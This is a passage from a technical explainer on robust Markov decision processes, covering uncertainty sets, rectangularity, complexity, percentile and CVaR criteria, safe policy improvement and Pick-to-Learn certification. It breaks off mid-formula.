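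*Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) introduced MDPs with upper and lower bounds on probabilities and rewards. A few years later, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui) proved the robust equation for more general sets, as Iyengar did independently. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the interval methods to the probability of reaching a target.

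Robust value iteration repeats the substitution just as ordinary value iteration does. With discounting, it converges to the same answer from any starting guess. This result is Iyengar's, and *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) restates it.

### The inner step

Consider an action with three possible next states, whose current values are 1, 0.6 and 0. For an interval MDP, the inner step takes four short moves:

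1. Give every next state its lower bound. These add up to 0.77 here, which leaves 0.23 to distribute.
2. Raise the worst state as far as its upper bound allows. The state with value 0 goes from 0.02 to 0.15, which uses 0.13 and leaves 0.10.
3. Do the same for the next worst state. The state with value 0.6 takes the remaining 0.10 and goes from 0.05 to 0.15.
4. Leave the other states at their lower bounds. The best state stays at 0.70.

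| Value of next state | Interval | Point estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The worst-case value is $0.70 + 0.15 \times 0.6 = 0.79$, compared with $0.82 + 0.12 \times 0.6 = 0.892$ for the point estimates. No plausible distribution gives a lower value, because moving more probability to a worse state would break one of the bounds. Treating the states in the opposite order gives the best-case value, 0.948. Programs that collect their own data often use this optimistic version to decide which actions to explore.

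An equally simple way to find the worst distribution in an $L_1$ ball is to move probability equal to half the radius from the best next states to the worst one. With a radius of 0.14 around the same point estimates, the distribution becomes (0.75, 0.12, 0.13) and the value becomes 0.822. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an algorithm for these sets, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than the size of the problem.

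Nilim and El Ghaoui preferred sets based on relative entropy to intervals, which they argued can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and make policies too cautious. Their inner step uses bisection, which repeatedly halves a range known to contain the answer. For a task with $N$ steps and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, this multiplies the computing time by about $\log(N/\varepsilon)$, leaving out constants. For 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.01, the factor is about nine.

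The robot at the stiff door shows how the inner step can change a decision. Suppose the intervals in the table now describe a gentle push, which gets the robot through, leaves it standing at the door or topples it. The robot has a longer record of hard pushes, which get it through with a probability between 0.88 and 0.92 and otherwise topple it. On the point estimates, repeated gentle pushes succeed with probability $0.82/0.88$, or 93%, against 90% for a hard push, so the plug-in policy is to push gently. In the worst case, they succeed with probability $0.70/0.85$, or 82%, against 88% for a hard push, so the robust policy is to push hard.

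### The guarantee

If the true model $P_0$ lies in the uncertainty set, then for every policy $\pi$

$$V^{\pi}_{P_0}(s) \;\ge\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V^{\pi}_{P}(s),$$

because a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any of its members. The robust policy therefore does at least as well in reality as its robust value. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in a paper that is also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that this holds with at least the confidence level of the uncertainty set.

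If the true model lies outside the set, the robust value is no longer guaranteed, and even a small error in the bounds can matter over a long task. For example, if a robot must complete 50 steps and the upper bound on its failure rate per step is 0.1%, its certified chance of success is $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, the real chance is about 86%.

The robust value can still hold when an interval misses the true probability. This happens if the true failure rate is below the interval's lower bound, or if the interval belongs to an action the policy never takes. Leaving a possible next state off the list is more serious, because that state then has probability zero in every model in the set, including the worst one. Raising the confidence level does not help, because it only widens the intervals for the states on the list.

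### Which choices nature can make separately

Rectangularity is the assumption that nature can choose the worst case separately for each state, or for each state and action. Suilen and colleagues illustrate it with a model in which three probabilities are unknown. In state $s_0$, action $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability $p$ and action $b$ leads there with probability $q$. In state $s_2$, the only action leads back to $s_0$ with probability $r$. They compare three uncertainty sets:

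| Constraints | What they link | Type |
|---|---|---|
| $p$, $q$ and $r$ each between 0.1 and 0.9 | Nothing | Rectangular by state–action pair |
| $p$ between 0.1 and 0.4, $q = 2p$, $r$ between 0.1 and 0.9 | Two actions in one state | Rectangular by state only |
| $p$ between 0.1 and 0.4, $q = 2p$, $r = p$ | Different states | Not rectangular |

When $q = 2p$, nature cannot combine $p = 0.1$ with $q = 0.8$, so making one action worse can limit how bad the other is. When $r = p$ as well, nature's choice in $s_0$ also fixes $r$ in $s_2$. Interval MDPs are always rectangular by state–action pair.

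When the transition probabilities of different actions in the same state are linked, the best policy may have to choose between actions at random. In another example from Suilen and colleagues, the probabilities for two actions depend on a single unknown $x$ between 0.1 and 0.9. Action $a$ leads to a state worth 50 with probability $x$ and otherwise to a state worth 100, and action $b$ swaps these probabilities. Always taking $a$ is worth only 55 in the worst case, at $x = 0.9$, and always taking $b$ is also worth 55 in its worst case, at $x = 0.1$. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth 75 whatever $x$ is, because any change in $x$ lowers the value of one action by as much as it raises the value of the other.

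This calculation assumes that $x$ does not depend on how the coin lands. If $x$ could depend on the action chosen, the worst case would be 55 again and the coin would not help. An unknown physical probability does not depend on a coin toss, so 75 is the relevant figure, provided that the link between the two actions is real. The 75 is an average, and each run still ends in a state worth 50 or 100.

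### What is easy and what is hard to compute

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem established which policies are good enough for discounted rewards, and how hard it is to calculate the worst-case value of a given policy. Their results for convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members, are:

| Convex uncertainty set | Policies that suffice | Evaluating a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular by state–action pair | No memory, no randomness | Polynomial time |
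| Rectangular by state | No memory, may need randomness | Polynomial time |
| Not rectangular | May need memory and randomness | NP-hard |

Intervals, $L_1$ balls and relative-entropy balls are all convex, but a finite list of possible environments is not. For non-convex sets, evaluation is NP-hard in every row of the table.

Earlier polynomial-time results mostly concern approximate answers with a fixed discount factor. Suilen and Pérez studied the exact question of whether some policy has a robust value above a given threshold, for uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities. They proved that the question is in NP when the sets are rectangular by state–action pair, which means a program can check a proposed policy in polynomial time. For sets that are rectangular by state alone, they could show only that the question is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with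 a polynomial amount of memory, which contains NP.

They also proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold question would solve parity games in polynomial time, which was a long-standing open problem when they wrote. This is no obstacle in practice when the discount factor is fixed, because they showed that robust policy iteration then takes polynomial time. Robust policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy against the worst case and improving it.

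### Sets that link different states

The robust Bellman equation fails when a shared quantity links different states. Imagine a drone that has to pass two gates and meets one gust at each. A gust comes from the left with an unknown probability $\theta$ between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise from the right. Half of the gusts from the left bring the drone down at the first gate, and half of the gusts from the right do so at the second. The drone passes both gates with probability

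$$\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{2}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1-\theta}{2}\right).$$

The lowest value is 0.54, which occurs at both $\theta = 0.2$ and $\theta = 0.8$. A planner that works one state at a time uses $\theta = 0.8$ at the first gate and $\theta = 0.2$ at the second, and gets $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. This is a valid lower bound, but no single value of $\theta$ produces it.

The formula also helps explain why the exact problem is hard. The success probability is low at both ends of the range and higher in the middle, so a search that only moves downhill may stop at either end. Both ends are equally bad here, but with many shared parameters there can be a vast number of such low points, all with different values, and the planner has to find the lowest.

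Uncertainty sets that link different states are harder to work with, but they use the data more efficiently. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that for large samples, the smallest possible confidence sets are ellipsoids of this kind. They offer two ways to evaluate a policy on these sets. The first moves downhill with random noise added, so that it can escape local minima. It finds the true worst case but is slow. The second is fast, but its error grows with how far the set is from being rectangular.

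Li, Kuhn and Sutter also give a method for finding a near-optimal robust policy. The number of iterations grows with the fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes sixteen times as many iterations. They note that, unless P equals NP, the hardness result rules out an algorithm whose running time grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

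Enlarging the linked set until it is rectangular takes less computation, and the guarantee still holds because the larger set contains the true model. Schnitzer and colleagues, whose method for shared parameters produces linked sets, measured how much precision this loses. Their tightest version chooses worst-case parameter values separately for each state–action pair from those that fit all the data, which requires solving a linear program for every pair in every sweep. On the smallest aircraft benchmark, it placed the optimal policy's success probability between 0.725 and 0.761 in 47 seconds. Converting the parameter region back into intervals first gave 0.719 to 0.767 in 6 seconds. On the smallest Mars rover benchmark, the tighter version timed out after two hours, while the interval version took about two minutes.

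The intervals are usually the better choice, but even the tighter version would give 0.36 for the drone at the two gates, because it too allows a different wind at each gate. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, looked for other structures that are neither as cautious nor as hard to compute with. They proved that only sets that are rectangular by state, including those rectangular by state–action pair, are tractable for every reward function.

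### Whether nature may change its mind

A robot's unknown slip probability in a given state is normally the same on every visit, but the robust Bellman equation allows it to change between visits. Iyengar called the fixed version static and the changing version dynamic.

Both versions give the same robust value when rewards are discounted, there is no time limit, and the uncertainty sets are rectangular by state–action pair. A robot that returns to a state faces the same future as on its last visit, so the worst choice is the same too. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved this, and also showed that it makes no difference whether the planner or nature moves first.

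With a time limit, the worst case can depend on whether the unknown probabilities may change between steps or must stay fixed. For example, suppose a robot has three attempts at docking, each of which succeeds with probability 0.4. After a failure it either stays in position or, with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.5, drifts to one side, where it gets only one more attempt, which succeeds half the time. Drifting after the first failure hurts the robot, because two more attempts from the original position would succeed 64% of the time. Drifting after the second failure helps, because the one remaining attempt from the original position would succeed only 40% of the time. The worst-case chance of docking is therefore 74.2% if the drift probability may change between attempts and 75.1% if it must stay the same. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that with discounting such gaps shrink geometrically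 as the time limit grows.

Planning for the dynamic version is always safe, because it includes the case where the probabilities stay fixed. It also covers a system whose probabilities drift, as long as each one stays inside its interval. Intervals learned from old data do not guarantee that future probabilities will stay inside them.

### Specifications with several stages

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about the order and timing of events, such as "collect the sample, then return to base, and never enter the crater". As with exact probabilities, planners reduce such a requirement to reaching a target by adding a record of progress to each state. The model then contains a copy of each physical state for each stage of the task. If the planner treats these copies as separate, the worst-case model can have different slip probabilities for the same patch of ground before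 and after the robot collects the sample. The resulting bound is valid but may be lower than necessary.

Intervals that include zero are harder to handle. For requirements without a time limit, a planner usually starts from the graph of possible transitions and looks for groups of states in which the system can stay forever while meeting the requirement. If an interval includes zero, nature determines whether the transition exists at all, so the graph is no longer fixed. Schnitzer and colleagues note that robust value iteration still works when the goal is just to reach a target, but that more general requirements need an extra assumption. The usual assumption is that the analyst knows which transitions are possible and can raise their lower bounds slightly above zero, as with the automatic door.

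An upper bound above zero can also cause problems when a task has no end. Suppose a robot must patrol forever on a route that passes a staircase. It has not fallen in 1,000 rounds, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of a fall is 0.3% per round. In the worst model, the robot is certain to fall eventually, and the robust value is 0. The same is true for any upper bound above zero, so no finite record can certify an endless patrol. An engineer can put up a barrier that rules out the fall, or set a time limit. Certifying a 99% chance of safely completing 1,000 rounds requires an upper bound of about 0.001% per round, which takes roughly 300,000 rounds without a fall to establish.

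Other specifications combine a reward with a limit on risk. Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu (2016), in *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints*, maximise the worst-case reward while keeping the worst-case probability of an error below a threshold. The best policy may then need both memory and randomness. If a risky route earns 10 with a crash probability of up to 10%, and a safe route earns 4 with no risk, a 5% limit rules out always taking the risky route. Choosing between the routes with a fair coin earns 7 on average and meets the limit, with a crash probability of at most 5%.

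Dimitrova and colleagues propose a simpler approximation. For each action, it subtracts from a risk budget the worst-case probability that the next step leads to an error, and it blocks any action that could exceed what remains. The policy always respects the limit, but the method counts the risk on a path in full, however unlikely the path is. If half of all runs pass through a stretch with a 10% crash risk, that stretch adds 5 percentage points to the overall risk, but the method counts 10.

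### Intervals for continuous systems

Intervals can also describe differences within a state. Givan and colleagues suggested this use for models that group many detailed states into one. On the factory floor from the earlier example, the sampled slip rate applied only to the routes the operators took, but an interval from 1% (dry patches) to 20% (wet patches) covers every route.

Control engineers use the same idea when they divide positions and speeds into regions. For each action, they bound the probability of moving from any point in one region to another region. Suilen and colleagues note that guarantees for the finite model also hold for the continuous system if the model represents that system in a suitable formal sense. Letting the transition probabilities change within their bounds at every visit to a region is realistic here, because the system may enter the region at a different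 point each time.

Using smaller regions usually narrows these intervals but increases the number of states. Collecting more data does not narrow them. When the system's behaviour must also be learned from samples, each interval must cover both the differences within the region and the sampling error.

### Tools and recent algorithms

PRISM and Storm, two widely used programs for verifying probabilistic models, both solve interval MDPs. In their 2024 survey, Suilen and colleagues judged PRISM slightly more advanced for intervals and Storm better for models with shared parameters. They found little general-purpose support for other uncertainty sets, including $L_1$ balls. Schnitzer and colleagues have since built their shared-parameter methods into PRISM.

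In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) ran PRISM's robust value iteration on a laptop, where it took 0.04 seconds for an aircraft model with 640 states and 468 seconds for an obstacle course with 113,036 states. Robust policy iteration may be faster because it needs fewer inner steps, but Suilen and colleagues knew of no thorough comparison.

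Huynh and colleagues compute a set of permitted actions for each state instead of a single policy. Any policy that uses only these actions meets the specification under every plausible model, so an operator or a learning program can choose freely among them. In one example, a fast move reaches the goal with probability 0.78, give or take 0.1, and a slower move needs two steps. If the required chance of success is 65%, the method permits only the fast move. Lowering the requirement to 60%, or narrowing the uncertainty to 0.05, permits both moves.

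Across the benchmarks, the permitted sets kept between 67% and nearly 100% of the available choices, while a single policy keeps between 24% and 50%. The calculation took 3 seconds on the large obstacle course, far less than PRISM's robust value iteration. On a vehicle model with only 567 states, however, it took 43 minutes, compared with 0.04 seconds for PRISM. The times are not strictly comparable, because PRISM computes the best worst-case value, whereas the new method only has to meet a threshold.

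Some tasks have several objectives, such as a vehicle's speed and its battery life. In *Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions*, Monir and Soudjani (2026) let the user set a target value for each objective. They treat value iteration as a dynamical system and use stability theory from control engineering to steer its values into a small region around the targets. This avoids the heavy computation needed to find the full curve of possible trade-offs.

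Engineers may also want a policy that people can read. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák et al., 2025) presents a method that searches for policies that work in every one of a finite set of environments and have a prescribed form, such as a small decision tree. A logic solver generates part of a policy, and a probabilistic model checker calculates whether any completion of it could still meet the required value. If none could, the solver discards all the completions at once. The method can also prove that no tree of a given size works in every environment, in which case the engineer has to accept a larger tree or a lower requirement.

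## What does worst-case planning cost, and what are the alternatives?

The worst-case value of a policy can be far below what the policy achieves. For the drone that meets different winds on different days, planning on merged intervals certified a success probability of 5.0%, while a method that kept the days separate certified 44.4%. Worst-case planning gives up performance because it allows the worst transition probabilities to occur in every state at once, and because uncertainty sets are usually larger than the decision requires.

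### Where the excess caution comes from

Suppose a robot has to cross ten segments of a route and has crossed each one 20 times without failing. With a uniform prior for each failure rate, a rectangular set that contains all ten true rates with 95% probability needs an upper bound of about 22% per segment. In the worst model every segment is at its bound, so the robot completes the route with probability $0.777^{10}$, or 8%. Under the same posterior, there is a 95% probability that the robot's chance of completing the route is at least 47%, and a probability of about one in ten trillion that it is below 8%. The gap is this large because a failure rate near 22% is plausible for any one segment but not for all ten at once.

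The set for a single action can also be too large. A confidence region contains the true distribution $p^*$ with high probability, so it satisfies

$$\Pr\left(\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') \le \sum_{s'} p^*(s')\,v(s') \ \text{ for every } v\right) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $v$ lists the values of the next states. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, point out that this is more than a planner needs. The inequality only has to hold for the values that the planner ends up computing.

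Take an action with five possible next states, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In 100 trials it led to each of them 20 times, so the average is 3. With a uniform prior where a prior is needed, the 95% lower bound on the average depends heavily on the set:

| Basis of the bound | Worst-case average |
|---|---|
| $L_1$ ball with the standard radius | 2.28 |
| Smallest $L_1$ ball with 95% of the posterior probability | About 2.5 |
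| The average's own 5% quantile under the posterior | 2.77 |

Even knowing how the next states rank in value helps. For an MDP with 100 states and 10 actions, Petrik and Russell's formulas for this case give the same radius with less than a fifth of the trials.

Petrik and Russell measured how much lower than necessary the bounds were in 200 simulated datasets for an action with five next states. They chose 95% confidence, so the lower bound could be wrong in 5% of datasets. The bounds from standard sets and from Bayesian regions were never wrong, so they were lower than necessary. Sets fitted to the known values gave bounds that were wrong about 5% of the time, as intended.

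Unlike a confidence region, a smaller set fitted to one list of values does not protect every policy at once. Its guarantee is also valid only if the prior is sound.

### What robustness costs in samples

An uncertainty set can also describe a real difference between the system that produced the data and the system where the policy will be used. The user then chooses the radius $\sigma$ and uses the samples only to estimate the centre of the set.

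Shi and colleagues, in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse sets defined by total variation distance, which is half the $L_1$ distance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy computed from samples comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value with about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\ \sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per state–action pair, leaving out constants and logarithms. For small $\sigma$, this matches the requirement for the plug-in policy. For larger $\sigma$ it is lower. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 1, the formula gives a million samples for any $\sigma$ up to 0.01, but only 100,000 for $\sigma = 0.1$.

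A larger radius can reduce the number of samples needed because it brings the values of different states closer together, and averages of less variable numbers take fewer samples to estimate. If nature can always move a tenth of the probability to the worst state, the system will reach that state in about ten steps on average, wherever it starts. Shi and colleagues prove that the best and worst states then differ in value by at most about $1/\sigma$, or 10, instead of 100.

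However, the saving applies to a policy that is close to the best one for a world in which disaster strikes every ten steps, and that policy may be a poor choice for the system that produced the samples. The constants in the proof are also far too large for practical planning. Its error bound has a factor of 1,508 in front of a square root, which multiplies the required sample size by more than two million.

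Total variation is a favourable case. Another common distance is the chi-square divergence, which divides each squared change in probability by the original probability. Suppose an action fails with probability $p$ and otherwise succeeds. In a chi-square set of radius $\sigma$, the worst-case failure probability is

$$p + \sqrt{\sigma\,p\,(1-p)},$$

as long as this does not exceed 1. With $p = 0.0001$ and $\sigma = 1$, nature can raise the failure probability from 0.01% to about 1%. But 1,000 trials would contain no failure 90% of the time, and the estimated worst case would then be zero. Missing the rare event causes an error of one percentage point in the robust value, a hundred times the error in the plug-in value. With total variation and a radius of 0.1, the estimated worst case would be 10% and the true one 10.01%, provided that the analyst has listed failure as a possible outcome.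 A user who is worried about rare failures therefore needs many more samples with a chi-square set.

### The percentile criterion

The calculation for the ten segments suggests a direct alternative, which is to maximise the value that a policy reaches with a chosen probability under the posterior. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, write it as

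$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{y}\ \left\{\, y : \Pr\left(V^{\pi}_{P} \ge y \mid \text{data}\right) \ge 1-\delta \,\right\}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the policy has a 95% probability of achieving at least $y$, given the prior and the data. For the robot's route, $y$ is 47%.

Delage and Mannor had shown that this problem is NP-hard, so Behzadian and colleagues use robust MDPs to approximate it. If the uncertainty set contains the true model with probability $1-\delta$, its robust value is a valid lower bound on the best $y$. The gap between them is at most

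$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \max_{s,a}\ \beta(s,a),$$

where $\beta(s,a)$, the span of the set, is the largest difference that the choice of distribution within the set can make to the action's value. A set can therefore be large without doing much harm, provided that it is narrow in the direction that affects the value.

In an example from Behzadian and colleagues, an action leads to one of three next states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is equivalent to having seen them 10, 10 and 1 times. Most of the uncertainty is about the split between the first two states, which does not matter because their rewards are equal. The expected reward is 0.19, and the action has an 80% probability of being worth at least 0.15. But a standard $L_1$ ball with 80% of the posterior probability gives a worst-case reward of about zero. A ball wide enough to cover the uncertainty about the first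 two states also includes distributions that put much more probability on the third. Behzadian and colleagues avoid this by weighting the $L_1$ distance so that moving probability to the third state uses up more of the radius.

Petrik and Russell fit the sets to the values more directly. The difficulty is circular, since the values depend on the sets and the sets on the values. Their algorithm works as follows:

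1. Start with one guess at the list of state values.
2. For each state and action, find the smallest set whose worst case is a valid lower bound for every list collected so far.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these sets.
4. If the sets also give valid bounds for the new values, stop. Otherwise add the new values to the collection and return to step 2.

If the loop ends, the policy's true value is at least the reported one with posterior probability $1-\delta$. The loop may never end, in which case the analyst can use ordinary Bayesian regions for the remaining states.

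Petrik and Russell tested the algorithm on two complete MDPs, one a model of pest control with 20 population levels. Its bounds were tighter than those from Bayesian regions but still never failed, even though the confidence level allowed some failures. The algorithm removes unnecessary conservatism within each set, but the model still allows the worst transition probabilities to occur in every state at once.

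The prior can matter more than any of these refinements. Ten separate uniform priors imply that, before any data arrive, the robot's expected chance of completing the route is below 0.1%. After 20 clean journeys, the 95% lower bound on that chance is 47% with these priors, but 87% with a single uniform prior on the success of the whole journey.

### A limit on the number of faults

Nature can also have a budget. In a model called *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, which Mannor, Mebel and Xu introduced, at most $k$ state–action pairs may depart from their nominal probabilities $\bar{P}$. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, define the set as

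$$\mathcal{P}_k = \left\{ P : P(\cdot \mid s,a) \in \mathcal{P}(s,a) \text{ for all } s,a, \text{ and } P(\cdot \mid s,a) \ne \bar{P}(\cdot \mid s,a) \text{ for at most } k \text{ pairs} \right\}.$$

The policy maximises its worst-case value over this set. Suppose each of ten segments has a nominal failure rate of 1% and a worst-case rate of 5%. The robot completes the route with probability 90% in the nominal model and 60% if every segment is at its worst. With a budget of two, at most two segments can be at their worst, so the worst-case probability is $0.95^2 \times 0.99^8$, or 83%.

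This guarantee holds only if every other pair has exactly its nominal probabilities. Sampled averages almost never meet this condition, because nearly all of them are slightly wrong, so a budget is better suited to isolated faults, such as a closed lift or a broken sensor, than to sampling error. A planner who faces both could give each segment an interval for sampling error and use the budget for deviations outside that interval.

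A limit on the number of faults favours policies that spread their risk. For example, a company might assign parcels of different sizes to four depots, one of which may close. If it divides the total size evenly, it loses a quarter of that total in the worst case, and any other division loses more. Dividing parcels evenly when they can't be split is a well-known hard problem. Wu and colleagues use a problem of this kind to prove that the planning problem is NP-hard for policies without randomness, even with two decision stages and only one reward that may change.

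For that restricted problem, Wu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that guarantees nearly a fifth of the best possible worst-case reward. When two sets of transition probabilities may change, even deciding whether any deterministic policy has a worst-case reward above zero is NP-hard. These results are theoretical, so they do not show how hard typical instances are.

Choosing between actions at random can also help here, as it did when two actions depended on the same unknown probability. Wu and colleagues report that Mannor, Mebel and Xu found an efficient method for randomised policies when only rewards are uncertain, and another for a version of the problem in which both the policy and nature's choices can depend on what has happened so far.

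### Improvement on a trusted policy

Many organisations already have a policy that works tolerably well. Their question is whether a new one would be better. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a policy safe if it does at least as well as this baseline $\pi_B$, and look for the largest guaranteed improvement:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \left( V^{\pi}_{P} - V^{\pi_B}_{P} \right).$$

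The chosen policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline is never negative, because keeping the baseline is always an option and gives an improvement of zero. If the true model is in the set considered, the chosen policy therefore performs at least as well as the baseline.

The usual test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. Petrik and colleagues show how this can reject an obvious improvement. In their example, both policies pass through an uncertain state that contributes between −10 and +10, and the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline beforehand. The new policy fails the test because its worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is +10, although the new policy is better by exactly 1 in every plausible model. Subtracting the two values under the same model removes the uncertainty they share.

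The subtraction makes the calculation harder because the worst-case model must make the new policy look bad and the baseline look good, and these requirements can conflict in a state that both policies visit. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for sets that are rectangular by state–action pair, and that the best policy may need randomness. In one of their examples, one action improves on the baseline by 1 in the first model and by 0 in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of a half.

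If the baseline's own transition probabilities are known exactly, its value is the same in every plausible model, and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues use this to approximate the general case by treating the estimates for the baseline's actions as exact and keeping the uncertainty for all other actions. This is reasonable if the baseline produced the data, since its actions will have the most trials. But if those estimates are poor, the true model may lie outside the reduced set of models, in which case the safety proof no longer applies.

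The approximation was first tested on a model of customers using a website, with results averaged over 40 runs. With few samples, it improved on the baseline much more than the usual test did, because it kept the baseline's actions in poorly understood states and changed only the others. The plug-in policy was sometimes much worse than the baseline. The second experiment involved buying and selling energy with a battery. The physics of charging was known, so only the transitions between 10 price levels had to be estimated from data, instead of the outcomes of 1,000 state–action pairs. The approximation again did best in most cases, but this result is averaged over only five runs.

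### A tie-break between robust policies

Several policies may share the best worst-case value and yet perform differently in every other model. Standard algorithms choose among them arbitrarily. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, add a second requirement. A policy $\pi'$ strictly dominates $\pi$ if

$$V^{\pi'}_{P} \ge V^{\pi}_{P} \ \text{ for all } P \in \mathcal{P}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\pi'}_{P} > V^{\pi}_{P} \ \text{ for some } P \in \mathcal{P}.$$

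A best-effort policy is one that no other policy strictly dominates. Abate and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty set is rectangular by state, at least one robust policy is also best-effort.

In their example, one action leads to a rewarding state with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.5, and a second action is always twice as likely to lead there. In the worst case, the probability is 0 and neither action earns anything, so the two are equally robust. If the probability is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the first action is worth 4.5 and the second 6.2. Only the policy that always takes the second action is best-effort.

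The algorithm first finds all the robust policies, then keeps those with the highest value in the most favourable model. If several remain, it compares how quickly their values rise as the model moves away from the worst case, and how slowly they fall as the model moves away from the best case.

Abate and colleagues tested worst-case planning on a grid where a robot could move in each direction using either of two actions. One action had a fixed probability of slipping, and the other had a range of possible probabilities with that fixed value as its upper end. Both actions therefore had the same worst case, but the second was never worse and could be better. PRISM chose the second action in 21% to 90% of states, depending largely on which action came first in the model file. Adding the best-case calculation raised this to 100%. The extra calculation roughly doubled the computing time for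 grids of 100 and 900 states, to about 4 seconds, but added only about 11% for 10,000 states.

The tie-break does not reduce worst-case performance and requires no further information, so there is little reason not to use it. However, it applies only to exact ties, so a policy whose worst case is lower by 0.001 is ruled out even if it is far better in every other model. Abate and colleagues leave such near-ties to future work.

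### Risk aversion as a form of robustness

Conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases, seems to deal with chance rather than with errors in the model. Mathematically, though, it is also a worst case over models. Let $\omega$ stand for a complete run of the system, with probability $P(\omega)$ under the chosen policy and total reward $X(\omega)$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[X] = \min_{Q}\left\{ \sum_{\omega} Q(\omega)\,X(\omega) \ :\ Q(\omega) \le \frac{P(\omega)}{\alpha} \text{ for every } \omega \right\},$$

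where $Q$ is a probability distribution over runs. To make the average as low as possible, nature raises the probability of the worst runs to the limit until the probabilities add up to one. The runs that receive this weight are the worst share $\alpha$.

The earlier farm example shows the equivalence. Its risky policy loses 48,000 dollars in 2% of seasons and earns 2,000 dollars in the rest. At a level of 5%, the worst case can multiply any probability by up to 20, which raises the bad season's probability from 2% to 40%. The average becomes $0.4 \times (-48{,}000) + 0.6 \times 2{,}000$, or −18,000 dollars, which equals the conditional value at risk.

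A planner who maximises conditional value at risk therefore also gets a guarantee against model error. If no run is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely in reality as in the model, the policy's true expected reward is at least its conditional value at risk in the model. The probability of a run is a product of transition probabilities, so errors in those probabilities multiply, and their product must stay within the limit. With a limit of 20, the true probabilities of four successive transitions can each be double the model's, which makes the run 16 times as likely, but doubling a fifth would make it 32 times as likely and exceed the limit.

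This protection has two gaps. First, small errors accumulate over long runs. If every slip is 10% more likely than the model assumes, a run with 50 slips is 117 times as likely. Second, the protection only multiplies the estimated probabilities, so an estimate of zero stays zero. Route B never fails in the estimated model for the robot's two routes, so it looks perfectly safe at any risk level.

Risk measures can also apply to uncertainty about the model itself. The percentile criterion is the value at risk of a policy's value under the posterior, and Behzadian and colleagues describe it as aversion to epistemic risk. Like any value at risk, it does not measure how bad the cases below it are. For the ten segments, the 5% value at risk is a 47% chance of completing the route. The conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst 5% of models, is 43%.

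### Certifying the policy itself

All of these methods except the last need a set or a distribution of models before they can say anything about a policy. *Pick-to-Learn* certifies the policy without certifying a model. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, start from $N$ independent runs and any algorithm that turns runs into a policy:

1. Begin with an initial policy, computed from a few runs set aside for the purpose.
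2. Test the current policy on every run not yet picked.
3. If it fails on any of them, pick one of those runs, preferably the worst, and recompute the policy from all the runs picked so far.
4. Stop when the policy succeeds on every run that remains.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, the risk that the final policy fails on a new run is at most $\varepsilon$, which depends only on the number of picked runs $k$, $N$ and $\delta$.

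A simple argument explains most of this. Fix any $k$ runs in advance and compute a policy from them. The other $N-k$ runs had no influence on it, so they work as a test. If the policy's risk exceeds $\varepsilon$, it passes all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}$. The algorithm chose its $k$ runs after looking at the data, but there are only $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose them. By the union bound, the probability that any such choice produces a risky policy that passes its test is at most

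$$\binom{N}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}.$$

The final value of $k$ is also not known in advance, so each of the $N$ possible values below $N$ is assigned an error probability of $\delta/N$. Setting the expression equal to $\delta/N$ gives a valid $\varepsilon$.

Paccagnan and colleagues use a sharper theorem, which exploits a regularity in how the algorithm picks runs. If someone deletes any of the runs that it did not pick, it still picks the same runs in the same order and ends with the same policy. With this property, $\varepsilon$ is the solution above $k/N$ of

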